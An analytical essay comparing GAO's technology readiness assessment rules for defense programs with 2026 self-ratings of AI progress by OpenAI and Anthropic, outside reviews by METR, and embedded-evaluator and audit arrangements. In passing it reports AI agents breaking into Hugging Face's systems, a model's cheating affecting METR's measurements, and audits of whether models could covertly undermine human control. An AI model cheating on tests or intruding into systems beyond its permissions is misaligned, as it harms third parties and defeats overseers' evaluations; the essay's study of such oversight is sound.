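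The condition is now in section 4252 of Title 10 (formerly section 2366b). Under the December 2024 text in the U.S. Code, a program can't receive approval until the official "confirms the following factors were considered". The second factor is that the "technology in the program or subprogram has been demonstrated in a relevant environment."

The two phrases are hard to reconcile. The factor describes the demonstration as already done, which suggests that it must happen before approval. But the official confirms only that they considered the demonstration, so they could find that it never happened and still approve the program. The section's new title supports this looser reading, since Congress replaced "certification required" with "factors to be considered". It made a similar change to the section on Milestone A.

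The 2024 law also removed the waiver procedure, the warning in budget documents, and a rule that barred the official from delegating the certification. The official must instead ensure that enough information exists to justify starting full development and that the plans for reaching production are sound. An immature program could be approved or refused under these requirements, depending on how strictly the official applies them.

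The looser wording is defensible, since the department approved the Columbia submarine with a waiver despite the old certification requirement, and a yes-or-no certification can encourage officials to hunt for a favorable reading of "relevant environment". But the old law required the department to tell Congress when a program fell short. Now the official need only state in writing that they considered the factors, so a committee may have to ask whether there was a shortfall.

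### Guides at other agencies

The Energy Department issued its guide in October 2009, according to GAO. The department's Office of Environmental Management, which treats radioactive waste, requires a readiness assessment and a plan for maturing weak technologies on every major project that develops new critical technologies. Both must be complete before officials approve the project's baseline. The department recommends the same for smaller projects.

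The Energy Department's threshold at that decision is TRL 6. Its officials told GAO that the next version of the guide would recommend TRL 7 for projects that cost more than $750 million or are the first of their kind. Raising the threshold for these projects is sensible, because an error costs more on a large project and engineers have less experience with a new design. The Defense Department and GAO have instead spent two decades arguing over which single level should apply to most programs.

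One part of an agency can issue a guide that the rest of the agency doesn't use. Eight months after the date on the Energy Department's guide, GAO found that the department was not systematically assessing two technologies for reducing carbon dioxide from coal plants.

NASA wrote its best-practices guide after its own reviews found that ratings varied between centers and between raters, so the guide concentrates on consistency.

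The Federal Highway Administration needed to know which of its research projects were ready to hand over to users and who those users might be. Its September 2017 guidebook uses readiness levels to sort projects and identify the next steps in research. Unlike the defense rules, the guidebook is not shaped by billion-dollar decisions.

### How GAO wrote its guide

When GAO began its own guide in January 2013, auditors had been criticizing assessments for years without a government-wide standard to judge them by. Few agencies had guides, and the government had no generally accepted method beyond the nine readiness levels.

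GAO consulted more than 180 experts from government, industry, nonprofit organizations and universities. They met in Washington and online, took part in focus groups, and commented on successive drafts. In August 2016, GAO published a full draft of the guide with six steps and invited comments for a year. A panel of GAO staff then spent almost two years reviewing more than 400 comments. GAO published the final version, with five steps, in January 2020.

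This process gives good evidence of what experienced practitioners think an assessment should include, but much weaker evidence that following their advice improves programs, because GAO did not compare programs that followed the steps with similar programs that didn't.

GAO used the 2016 draft of the guide to judge the Navy's Columbia assessment, then cited that audit as a case study in the final guide to show why the rules were necessary. The audit's findings may well be right, but they aren't independent support for the guide because GAO reached them by applying its draft.

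### The five steps

The final guide contains 29 best practices, divided among the steps as follows.

| Step | Main work | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the plan and select the team | Set the purpose, schedule and standards of evidence; recruit experts | 8 |
| 2. Identify the critical technologies | Draw up and confirm the list; record what the team left out and why | 10 |
| 3. Assess the critical technologies | Verify the tests; assign a level to each technology | 3 |
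| 4. Prepare the report | Present the evidence; check the facts; attach officials' response | 4 |
| 5. Use the findings | Inform the decision; deal with immature technologies | 4 |

More than a third of the practices concern the list of critical technologies, and only three concern the rating itself. That emphasis is appropriate because past assessments left technologies off the list.

In step 1, the program manager drafts a plan and the assessment team reviews it. The plan names the report's recipients, defines a critical technology, and sets out how the team will judge test results and handle disagreements. GAO also warns against building the schedule backward from a fixed date. If the team has to finish early without extra staff, it should reduce the scope and disclose that the assessment was less thorough.

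The plan covers one assessment, but a long program may need several. For such programs GAO recommends a strategy that lists all of them in advance and ties them to decision points, contract awards and major tests. A complex technology that enters development at TRL 4 will probably need more assessments than a simpler one that enters at TRL 6.

In step 3, the team interviews the people who ran the tests and checks the test article and the environment. GAO asks for tests to be repeated enough times to reach statistical significance, which is stricter than anything in the level definitions. GAO also lets engineers supplement the tests with calibrated models and simulations.

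The report in step 4 must cite its evidence down to the chapter or page, because a reader can't check a rating from a vague reference to "test results." If program officials find factual errors, the team corrects them and logs how it resolved each one, which makes it harder to quietly raise a rating and call it a correction.

For self-assessments, managers can cut the process down to a few practices, perhaps from steps 3 and 5 alone.

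### Credible, objective, reliable and useful

GAO assigns each practice to one of four qualities that a good assessment should have.

An assessment is credible if the team understands the system's requirements, the conditions of use and how the technologies will work together. It is objective if the data are trustworthy and the team's judgments are unbiased. It is reliable if the team follows a disciplined process that others could repeat, and useful if the report is detailed and timely enough for officials to act on.

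An assessment can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose an independent team rates the missile's infrared seeker without learning that the missile will be launched from ships. Its judgment may be objective, and another team could repeat every step, but the rating isn't credible because nobody considered salt corrosion. If a better team discovers the problem a week after Milestone B, its assessment is credible but too late to be very useful.

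Eight practices support credibility, eight support objectivity, and nine support reliability. Only four support usefulness, even though programs such as Future Combat Systems went ahead when officials could see that their technologies were immature.

### Matching the rules to the failures

The table pairs six of GAO's main rules with documented failures of the kind each rule could prevent. Some of the failures happened after GAO published the guide.

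| Rule | Documented failure | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record why the team excluded a technology | The Columbia assessment used an undefined phrase to exclude the power system | A team can record a bad reason |
| Verify the test article and test conditions | Joint Strike Fighter electronics flew at the wrong size and weight | Experts still have to judge what is close enough |
| Use a team from outside the program | Marine Corps officials did not consistently form independent panels | The program manager usually recruits the team |
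| Record dissent with its evidence | NASA board members wanted more freedom to express their opinions | A junior expert may not want a dissent on record |
| Deliver the report before the decision | The Army named the XM30's critical technologies seven years after the program began | Officials can read the report and proceed |
| Write a maturation plan for what falls short | Future Combat Systems still had immature technologies after five years | The plan may be too optimistic |

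The rule on dissent protects managers more clearly than it protects experts. GAO describes in detail how officials can object to a rating, but it largely leaves the method for documenting disagreements within the team to each assessment's plan.

### Technology maturation plans

A technology maturation plan lays out the work needed to raise an immature technology to the required level. GAO wrote its advice on these plans because many program offices assume that technologies will mature on schedule.

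The program manager chooses a planning lead, who starts from the assessment report and gathers further test data. For each technology, the plan lists the tasks, the organization responsible, the cost and the dates. It also specifies what result would justify a higher level and what the program will do if it doesn't get that result. The planners update the plan as engineers learn more, and finish each update before the next assessment.

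For a seeker at TRL 5, a plan might call for a representative prototype by March and a heat and vibration test by June. It would also need a fallback in case the prototype fails, such as switching to an older seeker with a shorter range.

GAO cites the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft as its example of a program with alternatives ready. None of the aircraft's four critical technologies was mature when development began in 2004, but the program had identified a mature backup for each. Officials said the aircraft could still meet its minimum requirements with the backups. After a 2006 assessment found the original four immature, the program changed its choice of critical technologies.

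The P-8A program acted on an assessment, which is rarer in the audit record than it should be. Its contract cost still rose by $1.2 billion, and the contractors estimated a delay of 7 to 14 months in building and delivering the aircraft. GAO acknowledged that nobody could tell how much the program would have overrun with the original technologies, so the case doesn't show how much money acting on the assessment saved.

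GAO's guide calls for outsiders to rate the technologies, but it lets the program manager appoint the lead planner and, with the chief engineer, approve the plan. This is a weakness because the program manager has the strongest reason to believe that a troubled technology needs only a few more months. Other officials may check whether the schedule and cost are reasonable, but GAO doesn't require an independent review.

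### Evidence of adoption

GAO's guide is advisory, but agencies have some reason to follow it because GAO has told them that its auditors may use it as a standard.

GAO said in the 2016 draft of the guide, and again in 2020, that it hoped the guide would revive assessments in the agencies that had played them down. It did not name the agencies or give their reasons, so the remark doesn't show how widespread the reluctance was.

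GAO itself adopted the guide's definition of a critical technology for its yearly review of NASA in 2021, and projects then listed more critical technologies. New projects explain part of the increase, but the clearer definition may also have led projects to list technologies they would otherwise have left out.

Nearly all of NASA's improvement in bringing technologies to TRL 6 on time came before GAO published even a draft of the guide, so it is not evidence that the guide works.

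In defense, the evidence since 2020 is discouraging. Eleven middle tier programs named no critical technologies when they started, so they skipped step 2 of the guide. In 2026 GAO was still recommending that the Space Development Agency carry out and document readiness assessments for its future batches of satellites. These cases come from audits of expensive programs, so a smaller program that followed the guide would be unlikely to appear in them.

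The GAO guide's examples of good practice include the P-8A and the Navy's 2019 review of the low-band jammer. The jammer program has since run into long delays, though mostly because of problems that no assessment could have prevented.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress passed a much broader overhaul of defense purchasing in December 2025. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) wrote in their summary that the act "reduces the complexity, cost, and risk of doing business" with the department. This refers to the risk that companies face when they sell to the government. Reducing it does not reduce the risk that the government takes when it buys something unproven, which is the risk that readiness assessments address.

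The 2025 act changed little in the Milestone B section. It removed one of the 15 factors, the one on a joint council's review of military requirements, and left the technology factor unchanged. The important change to the technology condition had come a year earlier.

The department's own policy has moved partly in the other direction, through its November 2025 strategy and its July 2026 agreement with GAO's recommendation on immature technologies in fast programs. If the department follows through, its policy could become stricter than the law, but later Pentagon leaders could reverse it without asking Congress.

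### Objections to the rules

To address the worry that the full process would discourage frequent assessments, GAO let managers adapt it for internal use. This is reasonable, though managers of a program under pressure may be tempted to drop the practices most likely to produce bad news.

The cost also depends on how good the technology is. GAO notes that an overdesigned system can prove itself with very little data, while a marginal one needs a lot. Suppose a generator must supply 100 kilowatts on average, and its results vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 10. If its average in testing exceeds the requirement by *m* kilowatts, the number of tests needed for 95 percent confidence is roughly:

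n = (1.645 × 10 / m)²

A generator that averages 120 kilowatts needs one test, while one that averages 102 needs 68. Requiring statistical significance therefore means the most testing for programs whose technology barely meets its target. These programs have the most reason to argue for an exception, but they are also the ones officials have the most reason to refuse.

A harder objection to answer is that the rating for a fast-moving technology could be out of date before anyone uses it. GAO wants the report well before the decision, but its experts thought a rating stays current for only one to six months. Writing the report can take several weeks, and officials then need time to review it. The mid-band jammer's last tests were about eight months old when the program passed Milestone B. A short update just before the decision would help if someone has kept the original evidence in order.

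Independent experts are also scarce in some fields. GAO suggests looking in outside laboratories, federally funded research centers and universities, or among retired staff. Retired engineers may know the technology best but still feel loyal to the office that developed it. Where a fully independent team isn't practical, GAO recommends a separate board to review the team's work. But the board needs experts too, and a very narrow specialty may not have enough for both.

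The most serious objection is that a program can comply with the rules without exercising much judgment. A program that follows 28 of the 29 practices is 97 percent compliant, but if it skipped confirming the list of critical technologies, the assessment may be nearly worthless. A compliance score can hide one fatal omission, just as an average TRL can hide one immature component.

GAO also cites anecdotal reports that program managers and developers have influenced ratings because of budget or schedule pressure. It attributes this to agencies judging managers on whether they deliver on time and within budget. In the guide, GAO therefore asks agencies to use professional judgment when reading assessment reports, but it doesn't propose changing how they evaluate their managers.

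## What the record predicts for self-assessed AGI levels

GAO wrote its guide to restrain people who want a high rating and have some freedom in how they get it. AI developers have more freedom than any program office because they write the definitions, choose the tests, rate their own systems and announce the results.

If developers respond to this freedom as defense and space officials did, they are likely to report their systems' strong abilities and leave out the weak ones, prefer test conditions that suit their systems, and rate those systems higher than outsiders do. When money or permission depends on a level, people are likely to try to influence the rating or change the rules behind it. Claims that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 allow a partial test of these predictions.

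### The scales and who applies them

Google DeepMind proposed its "Levels of AGI" in 2023. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the scale as running from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, a system that outperforms every human. The levels in between also compare systems with people. Level 4, for example, requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. The summary lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a Level 4 narrow system, but it lists no general system at that level.

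OpenAI has a different scale, which became public through press reports in 2024. Its five levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. These are roles that AI could fill, with no standard for how well it must perform in them.

Neither scale comes with an official assessor, a required set of tests or a decision that depends on the result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, acknowledges part of this problem. It says that work on AGI lacks empirical grounding, and proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

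*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scale. It sorts tests into families of ability, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A system reaches level ℓ only if, for every family *f*:

F_f ≥ θ_{f,ℓ}

Here F_f is the system's worst result on any group of tests in the family, and θ_{f,ℓ} is the pass mark for that family and level. This applies the lowest-rating rule from readiness assessments both within each family and across all of them. A developer could therefore raise its system's level by leaving out the weakest family, just as a program office can raise its readiness rating by leaving a technology off its list.

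The most important claims of 2026 used the companies' own measures instead of either published scale.

| Measure | Who gives the rating | Main evidence | What follows from a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | OpenAI | Records of how its researchers use AI agents | OpenAI meets a public target |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, using its own models | Share of its research work that AI performs at each level | Nothing automatic |
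| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Anthropic | Estimates of how much AI speeds up its research | Stronger security and monitoring |

### Which abilities reach the headline

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentary that draws on Axios reporting. Asked about AGI, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

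OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The best-known launch scores measured other abilities, with 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws. None of the three tests covers social interaction or a long job with changing goals.

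OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, comes closer to the charter's definition of AGI. But as Tech Trenches pointed out, OpenAI did not include Astra's GDPval result in the announcement or the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model.

The omission of Astra's GDPval score fits the prediction but doesn't confirm that OpenAI hid a weakness. Astra may have done badly on the test, or OpenAI, which published many other results, may have preferred newer tests. Even a high score would not have shown that Astra can do whole jobs, because GDPval tests single tasks.

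A weak ability is easier to see in the research intern claim, because OpenAI published data on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing and communicating. Between January and August, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, grew in every category. But high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

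OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", which excludes most of the planning that agents rarely do. That is a fair reading of "intern", since human interns don't usually set a laboratory's priorities. The headline omits this weakness in planning, but OpenAI described it in the same post.

Anthropic's index has a similar gap between its headline and its details. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

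AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90 percent of the work and a smaller role in the remainder, which is up to 10 percent. Under the lowest-rating rule, that remainder would put Anthropic's research as a whole below "collaborative". The rule would be a poor choice for an index meant to track a trend, but it shows that readers can learn little about the hardest parts of the work from "Claude leads 26 percent". Anthropic did say that Claude, its AI model, had not reached full autonomy in any measured area.

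### One model, two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses, or programs that connect a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations.

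ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The average is about 45 percent with the Standard harness and 98 percent with the Provider Adapter. Choosing the best of the six adapter results adds less than two points to the 98 percent average, so nearly all the advantage comes from the harness.

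OpenAI had argued for its preferred conditions before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it objected that the official setup understated the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any beyond the first.

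The prediction about favorable conditions therefore holds, but OpenAI has a good argument that the adapter may be closer to Astra's operational environment than the Standard harness is, because customers can use its models with these memory features. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter as a measure of how well a model works with its own company's tools. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

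Comparing results from different setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many accounts compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from a different setup, the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

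OpenAI's launch page quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based that judgment on results with the Provider Adapter, where Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and limited goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A TRL assessor would similarly have to ask whether a seeker that had passed every test in a chamber would work in real conditions.

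### Self-ratings and outside ratings

No outside group has independently rated OpenAI's research intern, so readers can't tell from the claim whether OpenAI rated it too generously. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

Assessors could disagree about this evidence. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days", but does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A strict assessor could reject the claim for that reason, while a lenient one could accept it because interns also need help.

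OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could raise the reported success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes and agents succeed at 48 of them. The reported rate would be 80 percent. If agents succeeded at only 10 of the other 40, the true rate would be 58 percent. OpenAI's data don't show whether the uncertain tasks were harder.

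Other figures in the post measure activity. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. OpenAI cautioned that research has many bottlenecks and its overall pace probably won't rise as fast as these numbers.

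Anthropic's index has no outside rating either. The company used its own models to rate the work and acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If a model misjudges its own research, a second copy of it may accept the same mistakes. Independent experts could measure how often this happens by rating a sample of the same tasks.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, checked another of Anthropic's self-ratings and found it too low. It spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold for this as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

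In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

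This is the reverse of the M-SHORAD missile program, where the program office rated some technologies lower than the contractors had. The disagreement here is small, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both "slightly below two" and "slightly above two" are well within that range.

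The choice of method also affects the result. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

Even a precise estimate would leave a question about what the threshold counts. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If research is moving at twice its former pace, the extra progress equals 1.0 times the old pace, and AI's share brings the total to:

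1 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.8

On this reading, Anthropic was still below two in October. If the threshold counts the whole increase, Anthropic was at about two. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic's employees gave AI much more credit than the company did. Those using its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This doesn't contradict a doubling in the overall pace, because people can do their own tasks much faster while the company still waits for experiments to finish. But such estimates are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, cited research on the difficulty of getting calibrated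 answers to similar surveys.

### When a level affects money or permission

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft meant that Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The 2023 contract reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Under that test, two equally capable systems could receive different ratings because one company was better at selling its system.

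Declaring AGI would have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. They removed the AGI clause in April 2026. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that revenue sharing would continue until 2030 regardless of AGI, and that OpenAI no longer had to announce whether it had reached that stage.

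OpenAI's president, Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days later. He said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His informal claim came after the contractual benefit of declaring AGI had gone, whereas the simplest version of the prediction was that OpenAI would declare AGI while doing so was valuable.

Astra's improvement over earlier models could explain the timing. The claim was also easier to make when no panel would examine it and Microsoft had no reason to dispute it. A company can still use such a claim to attract customers and investors without first proving it to them.

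The record supports a broader version of the prediction, because the companies changed the rules. Congress did something similar in 2024 when it turned the Milestone B certification into a factor for officials to consider. Removing a test has some advantages. Microsoft no longer depends on a definition nobody could apply with confidence, and OpenAI can say what it thinks about AGI without starting a contract dispute. But the public has lost a formal process that would have produced an answer.

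A high AGI level can also bring restrictions, which almost never happens to a defense program that reports a high TRL. Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches its acceleration threshold. It therefore has a reason to rate itself just below the threshold. Anthropic expressed more confidence in its public report than in its private one that it had not reached the threshold, which fits that incentive. But the private estimate was also below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, so honest disagreement could explain much of the gap.

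In August, by contrast, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, its label for a level that requires stronger security. The following week, in the training work it analyzed, OpenAI cut the computing power allocated to Astra-class models by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the cut.

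Those figures imply that the rating reduced OpenAI's total use of computing power by only about 2 percent. For every 100 units that Astra had used, it lost 59.2, and other models gained about 50.3. That gain was a rise of 17.2 percent, so the other models must have started with about 293 units, and the total fell from 393 to 384. A company that can move its computers to other work has less reason to hide a high rating, although the restrictions still slow its most advanced model.

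### Candor and outside testing

Developers published several of the facts that weaken their own claims, although the readiness record might lead one to expect them to suppress bad news. OpenAI reported how often humans had to intervene. The same weekend, its chief scientist wrote about the growing dangers of faster AI progress and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish a conclusion less favorable than the company's own.

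Some developers also use outside testers extensively. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. The index gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be more open than the industry as a whole.

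Outside testing doesn't always produce a clear rating. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

The companies disclosed these facts mostly by choice, and could withhold them next time. GAO can ask a program office the same questions every year, as it did with NASA's projects. Readers of OpenAI's next progress report will depend on OpenAI to publish the same measurements, including any that have worsened.

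### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer testing the infrared seeker knows what missile it belongs to and what heat it must survive. An AGI level isn't tied to a particular product or mission. "Better than most skilled adults" doesn't specify which tasks matter, how long they last or how serious an error would be, so assessors can't derive a relevant environment from it. Claims about a specific job, such as research at OpenAI, come closer to meeting the conditions that make TRLs useful.

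AI models also change faster than most weapons. METR published its review on November 5, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models. The review was still useful for judging whether Anthropic's August report was right, but it was already out of date as a rating of Anthropic's best system. A new harness can also change a level by improving what the same model achieves.

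AI assessors have less assured access to evidence than GAO, which works for Congress and does not depend on a program office's goodwill. METR received what it called "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic, but only because the company offered it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

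Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). GAO also withholds information, as it did with the scores for individual Joint Strike Fighter technologies, but Congress can ask to see it. Of GAO's four qualities, METR's assessment is weakest on reliability, because another team can't repeat an analysis without the evidence.

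METR has few people for the volume of material it has to review. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

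The claims examined here are also few, and they come from two companies that publish more than most. They can show that a pattern seen in defense and space occurs in AI, but not how often.

### Outside checks and their status

Of the recent checks, only the expert panel in the OpenAI-Microsoft agreement was designed to verify a claim of AGI. It lasted from October 2025 until the companies dropped the clause in April 2026, and OpenAI never submitted a declaration to it. A company can therefore now claim AGI without meeting any minimum standard, much as a program can enter the middle tier pathway without a minimum TRL.

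Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, are a newer idea. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for this access. Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

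On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | Main task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with limits on which employees they can interview |
| METR | Look for undesirable behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
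| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the assessors' right to explain publicly what they could not examine is an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what employees told the assessors, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms resemble GAO's rule that a readiness report should record disagreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which its staff will work.

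Critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

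The critics are right about the access, since an ordinary employee does not need approval to talk to a colleague. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None is assigned to check the research intern claim either. The assessors could still find relevant evidence, because some will see how unreleased models behave.

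Anthropic's position is less clear. McCandlish said METR's 11-week study began before the September pledge and was separate from the promised embedded evaluators. He also said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands under its safety policy. METR's study is the closest thing yet to an independent readiness assessment of an AI milestone, although it was never meant to be permanent.

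The remaining check comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

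OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can thus choose its auditor and negotiate the terms of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide them.

On the day of the signing, an executive order gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". A precise definition could give outside assessors a fixed standard to test against, which AGI levels have lacked. But the accord's auditors are responsible for checking safety controls, and nobody has yet assigned them to decide whether a company's system meets the definition.
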